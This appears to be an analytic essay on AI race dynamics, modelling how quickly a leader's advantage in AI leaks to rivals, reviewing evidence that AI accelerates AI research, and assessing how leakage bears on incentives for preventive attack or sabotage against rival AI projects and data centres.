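If λx is negative, copying closes the technology gap. At −0.14, half the gap would disappear in about five years if nothing else affected it. If λx is positive, the gap widens by itself, because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI faster. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion.

Sytsma bases the ranges for λz on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and those for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. But nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma lets them vary between no effect and a very strong one.

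If λx is positive, the lead always grows in this model. If it is negative, copying works against the other feedbacks. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows when

βρ > λxλz.

On the left is a loop in which using AI improves it and better AI spreads further. On the right are the rates at which the follower catches up, both negative, so that their product is positive. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. With scarce hardware, the lead grows when

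βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The feedback loop now depends on money. The leader earns more, so it buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns more from it. A chip shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because a poorer follower cannot afford as many chips.

In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, whether the lead grows depends on how plentiful hardware is. The case sets λx, λz and λh to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows because βρ is 0.08, which exceeds λxλz at 0.0225. The logarithm of the lead eventually grows at about 13% a year, at which rate a lead of two to one becomes four to one in roughly five years. With scarce hardware, the lead shrinks because βμ is 0.010, below the 0.015 needed for growth.

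Scarcity decides the outcome here, because the leader's use of AI soon outgrows its advantage in hardware. The lead shrinks, but extremely slowly. After the first few years, a lead of two to one would take about 32 years to fall to 1.4 to one, which would be little comfort to the follower's government. If μ were 0.065 instead of 0.05, the lead would grow.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps growing until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it concerns wealth rather than the ability to force others to obey. It does not require an intelligence explosion, since the loop through hardware can produce such a lead even while technology is leaking to the follower.

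### Four thousand simulated races

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from these ranges. The simulations differ in how long the head start lasts and how quickly investors put more capital into the richer bloc.

| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but to less than 100 times | Leader has at least 100 times the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
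| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

With head starts of 6 and 12 months, the results fall in the same range. Overall, the lead shrinks in 20 to 24% of runs and grows to a hundredfold income gap in 39 to 62%. The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open such a gap in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

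In these runs, a short head start is nearly as useful as a long one. Making the head start eight times as long has almost no effect on how often the lead grows. With fast investment, it raises the share of runs with a hundredfold gap only from 46% to 62%. This supports the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive, if the feedbacks are as strong as the simulations assume.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) have an intelligence explosion, and these take about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 get there by the loop through hardware, which usually takes longer, and only two by the development flywheel. A leader whose use of AI spreads fast enough to drive the flywheel usually runs short of hardware, and the loop through hardware then takes over.

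### How the ranges shape the results

The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of it is positive. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore assume an intelligence explosion from the start, and in all of those the lead must grow. This assumption explains most of the headline result. A hundredfold gap appears in about 78% of the runs with a positive λx, but in only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative one.

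We can use these two figures to estimate results under other assumptions. Someone who puts the chance that λx is positive at 20% would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time, rising to about 42% if they put that chance at 50%. Sytsma uses the simulations to map what could happen under deep uncertainty, not to forecast, and the percentages should not be read as probabilities.

A growing lead may also be fairly harmless. In the 28% or so of runs in which the lead grows without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years averages only 1.3 times the follower's, equivalent to growing about 1.3 percentage points a year faster. These runs count as decisive economic advantage because the gap would keep widening, but most governments would probably not regard a rival 30% richer as having won.

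The upper limit for λx rests on a short chain of guesses. Sytsma takes earlier estimates that software for AI improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, which means doubling every six months, and that automated research would speed this up by a factor m of between three and six. The formula is

λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4,

where s is the part of software progress that matters for the wider economy and θ is the part of the speed-up that the follower fails to copy. With s at a half, θ at a quarter and m at four, λx comes to about 0.5.

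The model is supposed to help settle how much of the speed-up stays with the leader, but that share, θ, is an assumption. If the follower copies everything, θ is zero and the speed-up does not widen the gap. The simulations show what happens if the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, but they provide no evidence that it does.

Sytsma also assumes that copying closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however large the gap is. If the follower closed a larger fraction when the gap was larger, because it had more to copy, the lead would eventually level off at a very large size. If Bostrom is right that a follower far behind cannot understand or use the leader's ideas, copying would weaken as the gap widened, and the lead would grow faster than in the model.

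### Trying to stop a lead that is already growing

Sytsma then asks what a follower could do late in the race. The test starts when the leader's income first reaches five times the follower's, in runs that would otherwise end with a hundredfold gap. Under a policy called full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Under ecosystem containment, the follower mainly tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

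| Policy and strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, no explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial fails to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delays the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Strong denial works better when the follower applies it early, which avoids the gap in about a quarter of the runs with an intelligence explosion. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, and that a follower that waits for proof may act too late.

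But the policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are weak. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while positive values of λx go up to 0.50. Strong denial can therefore make λx negative in at most about 12% of cases, close to the 11.5% in which it works. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would do better in the model, so the table doesn't show that a growing lead can't be stopped. The good results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs.

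### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A positive λx requires AI to speed up the research that improves it. This could happen fastest in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026 and estimated that its progress on well-defined tasks since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, which implies that AI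 alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If Anthropic's researchers could run many more experiments, AI would deserve less of the credit. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

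The estimate led the AI Futures Project to forecast that advanced AI would arrive much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that, unless developers deliberately slow down, all its contributors now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. The earliest of their previous forecasts gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

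Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating. For the second, he divides the feedback into three stages: better AI does more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If each improvement led to another 80% as large, the total would be only five times the first improvement. If each led to another 120% as large, the total would keep growing until something else ran out.

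Davidson finds good evidence in the METR study that the first stage is stronger than he had thought. The second stage is less certain, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more reasoning by AI cannot replace it. Progress did speed up without faster growth in training compute, so the most extreme version of this worry is wrong. But a shortage of computing power could still stop the speed-up once progress reaches several times today's pace. He thinks the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that "it could still go either way."

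OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of the models' perplexity, a common way to express loss, fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

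This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as productive. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had simply failed to enlarge its basic training runs for two years, then applied two years of human research and unused computing power all at once. Loss also measures only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

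Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability show no such break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. So the figures show that OpenAI's basic training has improved very quickly, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

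An older explanation, the development of reasoning models, also accounts for some of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures as early as April, and attributed them to these models. Human researchers developed the first reasoning models without much help from AI.

### Does the speed-up stay with one laboratory?

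Even if AI is speeding up research, λx is positive only if the leader benefits more than its followers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) gives a reason to doubt that the leader does. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and OpenAI led for a while. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and it caught up. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice, so Anthropic may just have learned to do what OpenAI had done about a year before.

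If that is right, the speed-up METR measured is largely a follower catching up. METR's own results are consistent with this, since its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier pace when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny suggests the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

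According to nostalgebraist, progress at each laboratory was also roughly steady before and after its jump. If a leader goes from one step a month to two while its follower stays at one, its lead grows by 12 steps each year. In an intelligence explosion, the lead would grow by more each year than the year before. Most of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with a single jump, although a year of data is too little to rule out the beginning of a steeper curve.

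Followers can buy some of the speed-up. When a laboratory sells its best coding model, other AI companies can use it in their own research, and the laboratory keeps for itself only the extra help it gets from models it has not released. Knowledge of how to use AI in research may leak too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for its redactions, which were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks that it knows something worth copying and that its competitors could copy it.

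Small companies can also find large improvements. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, for around $500,000. With $4 million, the company trained a model that predicted text better than every publicly downloadable base model. Even a leader that keeps its methods perfectly secret cannot count on being the only one to discover them.

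The lags of Chinese and other open-weight models also help test whether a leader's speed-up spreads to followers. Suppose a follower was four months behind Anthropic in October 2025, when Anthropic's progress rose to 1.9 times its old pace, and the follower kept to that old pace. By December 2026 it would have been nearly nine months behind. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind on a general index, so followers seem to have sped up too. But tests with secret questions have shown lags of eight to ten months, about what we would expect if followers had gained little. Overall, this evidence tends to support the view that a speed-up spreads, but does not prove it.

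The United States might keep a lead that no single American company could. OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic are all American, and methods can pass between them without reaching China. The American lead would be more likely to last if Chinese companies lacked the chips to run large numbers of AI researchers.

Sytsma's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the present speed-up could widen a lead. If AI makes the leader's research 1.7 times as fast but doesn't speed up the follower's, and a quarter of the difference lasts, λx is about 0.12 and the technology gap doubles in nearly six years. If AI also makes the follower's research 1.4 times as fast, λx falls to about 0.05 and doubling takes around 13 years. At either rate, followers would copy a lead of a few months long before it grew much.

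The gap would double in six months only if λx were about 1.4, nearly three times the highest value Sytsma simulated. On the same assumptions, the leader's research would have to run about nine times as fast as before while the follower's did not speed up. Progress that fast is possible if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. But the leader would also have to keep its AI researchers and their methods to itself during those six months, and no laboratory has yet kept a comparable advance from its competitors for much more than a year.

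## What a leaking prize does to the case for preventive attack

If rivals copy each advance within about a year, a lead in AI is worth much less than it would be if it lasted. This weakens the case for attacking a rival to stop it from leading, but some motives for an attack do not depend on how long the lead would last.

### Putting a value on a lead

A simple formula shows how much leakage matters. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a leader has an advantage that nobody else has, worth A a year. The advantage grows at a rate g and leaks to others at a rate δ, and the leader discounts later gains at a rate r. If r + δ is larger than g, the advantage is worth

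A / (r + δ − g)

today, less what the leader spends on keeping others out and on ruling whatever it has won.

At a discount rate of 5%, an advantage that yields 100 a year and does not grow has a present value of 2,000 if nothing leaks, or twenty years of gains. If half of what remains leaks each year, the present value is about 135. If half leaks every three months, it is about 35, or little more than four months of gains.

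Growth can change these results completely. The growth rates in the table leave out leakage.

| How fast the advantage grows | No leakage | Half leaks each year | Half leaks every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2,000 | 135 | 35 |
| Doubles every two years | No limit | 252 | 40 |
| Doubles every six months | No limit | No limit | 70 |
| Doubles every two months | No limit | No limit | No limit |

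"No limit" means each year adds more than the one before, so the total keeps rising for as long as the growth lasts. With any leakage, this happens roughly when the advantage takes less time to double than half of it takes to leak.

The table helps explain why people disagree so strongly about the prize. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom think growth could be fast enough to put a leader in the bottom row. Nordhaus's and Teece's evidence about earlier inventions belongs in the top row, towards the right. Fearon's doubts are about the costs the leader has to subtract, which could be larger than any number in the table if they include a nuclear war.

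Small changes in assumptions can greatly change the value of the advantage near the point where that value becomes infinite. If half of the advantage leaks each year, it is worth about 2,300 when g is 0.7, but its value has no limit when g is 0.8. Over the first ten years, the gains are about 810 and 1,350 respectively, so most of the difference comes from gains more than a decade away. A government that cares mainly about the next ten years therefore has less reason to be swayed by the infinite total.

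The formula values a single advantage, but a leader that keeps inventing will replace what leaks. If it gains a new advantage of the same size every year and half of each leaks annually, the series is worth about 2,700, compared with 40,000 without leakage. Leakage removes 93% of the value whether the leader has one advantage or a series of them, but much more remains for a leader that can keep inventing.

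The formula also limits how much a leader should give up to keep its methods secret. Slowing the leak from half every three months to half every year adds about 100 to the value of one advantage. If the necessary controls would cause losses greater than that, through lost sales and slower research, the leader would do better to let the methods spread.

### Why leakage counts twice against an attack

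Powell's condition for preventive war assumes that the rise in a rival's chance of winning is permanent. If AI is going to raise that chance permanently by 40 percentage points, the declining state prefers war as long as war would destroy less than 29% of what is at stake.

Suppose half of the rival's advantage leaks away each year. With later years discounted at 5%, the average rise is only about 2.7 percentage points. In this rough adaptation of Powell's model, the state prefers war only if war would destroy less than 3% of the stakes. A war between the United States and China would almost certainly destroy more than that.

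Leakage also makes a strike less likely to work. Bombs can destroy buildings and chips, but the methods survive in published papers, downloaded models and the knowledge of people who work elsewhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq still had its scientists and began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. China has dozens of companies building competitive models, so the survivors of a strike would have a lot to rebuild from.

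A strike would then mostly delay the rival's lead. If the delay were two years and events then unfolded as they would have without the strike, the attacker would avoid only about a tenth of the loss it had feared, again with a discount rate of 5%. The delay would be worth more if the attacker used it to catch up, but a follower that can already copy the leader may be able to do that without a war.

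This argument is weaker for hardware. A country that lost most of its advanced chips might need years to replace them, even if it still had all its methods, and export controls would make the wait longer. A strike on data centres could therefore do lasting damage to a rival whose power came from running millions of copies of a model, but it would do much less against a model that was dangerous on a few hundred chips.

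### What race models assume about the loser

In Tan's model of a race between two states, the loser gets almost nothing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets the loser's gain vary. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets W, and the other gets L as the technology spreads. If either country accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' payoffs by c. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

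Each country does better to accelerate, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would be better off if both were careful. If c is larger than the left side, mutual caution becomes stable, since neither country gains by abandoning it. But accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates, so they could still end up in a race neither wants. The paper concludes that each country would need some way to check what the other is doing.

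We can combine this condition with the leakage formula. Suppose AGI is worth the same amount each year to any country that has it. If half the leader's advantage leaks each year, the loser eventually gets 93% as much as the winner. With x at 0.2, mutual caution is then stable if the cost of catastrophe is more than 2% of W. If the loser got nothing, that cost would have to be more than 30% of W.

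In another version of the game, development goes on in rounds, and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. If W is 100, L is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects to gain 14 when AGI arrives. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, careful development needs to earn only about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone to outweigh this gain. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 14 more per round. Caution therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, even if the loser's share stays the same.

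*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies instead of countries. Faster research gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe in which all three would lose everything. In the main example, companies that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

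The companies race because each wants the prize and bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing only the contest for the prize would close more than nine tenths of the gap between a 75% risk and a 4% risk, leaving the risk at about 11% or less. The prize accounts for less of the gap if Gan removes the other cause first. Averaged over the two orders of removal, it accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in a version where racing carries a 25% risk.

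These figures show how strong the motive would have to be for racing companies to put half of their computing power into research, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. They change with the assumed speed and risk, and they do not measure how much real companies want the prize.

Gan also considers the fastest possible leakage, in which every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research, because its discoveries would advance everyone's models. All three companies would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases are late and incomplete, so they would have a smaller effect, and foreign competitors could use them too.

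*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits throughout the race, even when behind. Each firm's profit rises as its own technology improves and falls as its rival's does. Developing the technology further carries a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end all profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the percentage increase in profit from gaining a year's progress on an equally advanced rival.

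Suppose a year's progress adds 10% to a firm's profits. Both firms would then stop by the time the risk of disaster reached 10% a year. If three quarters of any advance leaked to the rival at once, a year's progress might add only 2.5%, and both would stop at a risk of 2.5%. But they may both continue until a disaster happens if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each suspects that the other never will, and a smaller prize would not remove that suspicion.

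None of these three models lets anyone attack. We can add an attack to the game that Abraham and colleagues describe. Suppose a strike costs w and has a chance p of disabling a rival that is accelerating. If it succeeds, the attacker builds AGI carefully and gets W. If it fails, the rival gets there first. The strike is better than joining the race at even odds if

(p − 0.5)(W − L) + pc > w.

Leakage reduces the first term by bringing L closer to W, but it doesn't change the second, the catastrophe that the attacker hopes to avoid by stopping a reckless rival. With W at 100, c at 10 and a 90% chance of success, a state would accept losses of up to 49 from attacking if the loser of the race got nothing. If the loser got 93, the state would accept losses of only about 12, and the catastrophe term would account for three quarters of that.

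### Motives that survive leakage

A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to stop a rival even if it expects to share the gains. It might also fear a brief lead, because a rival with a few weeks of military superiority could demand territory or disarmament, and keep those concessions even after its methods leaked.

A one-off gain of this kind can be worth more than the rest of the prize. When half of the advantage leaked every three months, the yearly gains were worth 35. If the leader also has a 10% chance of forcing a permanent concession worth 2,000, that adds 200. A country with nuclear weapons is much less likely to be forced into such a concession, so the motive for preventive attack is strongest for countries without them, which are also the least able to attack a great power.

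A state that does not expect to win the prize may still attack to deny it to a rival. Even if its own leads never last, it could reasonably fear a rival's lead if it thinks the rival is better at keeping secrets. American advances leak through products on sale and through staff who change employers. A government that kept its best models off the market and watched its researchers closely might lose only half of its advantage in five years. The advantage would then be worth about 530, four times as much as one that halved each year.

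Leakage can make a leader more aggressive. If half of its advantage disappears every three months, a leader that waits six months has only a quarter of it left. A government that would have been content to hold a lead lasting decades might therefore make its demands immediately. Its rivals can foresee this, so a short lead may frighten them more in its first weeks than a long one would.

Patell and Guest consider ways to reassure rivals during such a period. Since a leader could break a promise of restraint, they discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten another country's survival. If the lead were short, the leader would have to take these actions before the lead began.

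### Attacks to protect a monopoly

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI would tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

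The leakage formula suggests one reason why. Faster leakage makes an attack less attractive to a follower, because it shrinks the leader's prize, but it gives the leader more to gain from an attack that would stop the leakage. An advantage worth 2,000 if nothing leaks is worth only 135 if half leaks each year, so an attack that stopped all leakage would be worth 1,865 to the leader. If half leaked every three months, the same attack would be worth 1,965. A leader that expected to keep its advantage anyway would not have this reason to attack.

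The leader would also know that AGI was possible, and AGI might have given it better weapons. A follower that attacked to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast, using the weapons it already had.

But an attack can stop the leak only if it stops every important follower. The nearest follower may be another company in the leader's own country, as OpenAI was when it nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks. Others may be in allied countries. A leader could use regulation to stop domestic companies and diplomacy to stop allies, but bombing its enemy would stop only that enemy. The United States had only one serious rival during its four-year nuclear monopoly, and it did not attack that rival.

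Burdette and Demelash's estimate is at the low end of the debate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are at the high end and consider preventive conflict quite likely, according to Patell and Guest. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as preventive conflict, since covert sabotage is much easier to imagine than open war.

### Acting on a belief about the prize

A government will decide whether to attack based on what it believes the prize is. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can do. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could lead to war.

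Doubt about leakage has a similar effect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90% chance that half of a rival's advantage will leak each year, and a 10% chance that none of it will. The expected value of the advantage is about 320, more than twice what it would be if the government were sure about the leak. Even good evidence that followers catch up quickly can therefore only partly reassure a government, and the evidence is harder to trust when the leader keeps its best models secret.

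Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI will meet many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory in a major war difficult, and that preventive conflict is unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree. That prediction depends heavily on persuading them. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) sees a dilemma in Burdette and Demelash's research, because teaching officials how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to go to war over it. The danger would be greatest if officials heard about the power of AI but not about how quickly others copy it.

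Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the same collection, arguing that fast competition is already leading companies to neglect safety. Leakage supports part of each argument. Followers learn more about what the leader can do, but they also get powerful models before anyone has had much time to make them safe.

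Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack into three groups. A country can make the attack less likely to succeed by hardening or hiding its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, although this works badly against sabotage or assassination if nobody can prove who was responsible. Or it can make peace more attractive, for example through transparency or agreements to share technology.

Deliberately sharing technology reduces the follower's fear for the same reason that copying does, and it can happen sooner and cover more of the technology. The leader also gives up less than it seems to if the follower would have copied most of the technology within a year. Hiding facilities may increase the follower's fear, because a follower that cannot see them may overestimate the threat.

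*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests a policy that does not depend on winning the race or slowing it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled forces. This is much easier if leads are short. A country that expects to catch up in nine months only has to protect itself until then, which should cost less than a war.

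### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their regime of deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the AI superpowers are already in this regime, since a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. Rivals could begin by secretly degrading a project's training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that the targets in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument include the energy supplies that frontier training needs.

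A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of preventive attack is not credible. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack.

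Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly argues that the approach of superintelligence would be much harder to detect than a secret Soviet nuclear test was. Sputnik surprised Washington in 1957, and DeepSeek's cheap and capable models did so again.

Leakage gives a further reason to doubt a rival's threat of preventive attack. A rival has little reason to risk nuclear war over an advantage it will soon share, and the leader knows this. But leakage also makes the leader less likely to achieve the sole dominance that the threat is meant to prevent. The threat is most credible when the leader's methods leak slowly and its abilities grow fast.

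Sabotage can still be worthwhile when the prize leaks, provided it does the attacker almost no harm. In the example based on Powell's model, leakage reduced the acceptable damage from 29% of the stakes to about 3%, which rules out a major war but not a cyberattack that ruins a training run. A state might therefore sabotage a rival repeatedly to gain a few months' advantage. The main danger would be escalation, since the victim might mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one.

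### Planning for strikes on Chinese data centres

The most prominent recent proposal to prepare for open attacks is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes recommends that the US government run an exercise on how it could keep China from building AGI, and at what point it might act. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, drew attention to the most extreme possibility, military strikes.

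Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough even though the United States is ahead. In that case, he wants the US government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has finished its AGI system. Officials would have to work out in advance which data centres to hit, which weapons to use and what evidence would justify an attack. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

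The proposal is less of a call for war than headlines suggested. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* notes that Stokes describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, still called the idea "the height of recklessness", because the attack would be based on how China might use its data centres in the future.

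Stokes himself is cautious about the prize, arguing that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The country that built it would still have to find valuable tasks for AGI, do them at a reasonable cost and turn the results into wealth, power and influence, which could take longer than a rival needs to catch up. A strike just before China built AGI would also come when the Americans knew least about what AGI could do.

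Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. If China's prize leaked this way within six months, China would have only a short time to exploit its lead, and the United States would have much less to gain from bombing. He admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets, so they would need to prepare well before a breakthrough.

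Theft might not be necessary, because anyone could download most of the best Chinese models of 2026. If a Chinese company published the weights of an AGI system, American companies could run it the same day, probably on more and better chips than its makers had. The case for a strike therefore depends heavily on China keeping its breakthrough secret. Beijing might well order secrecy if it thought AGI was close, and American planning for strikes would give it another reason.
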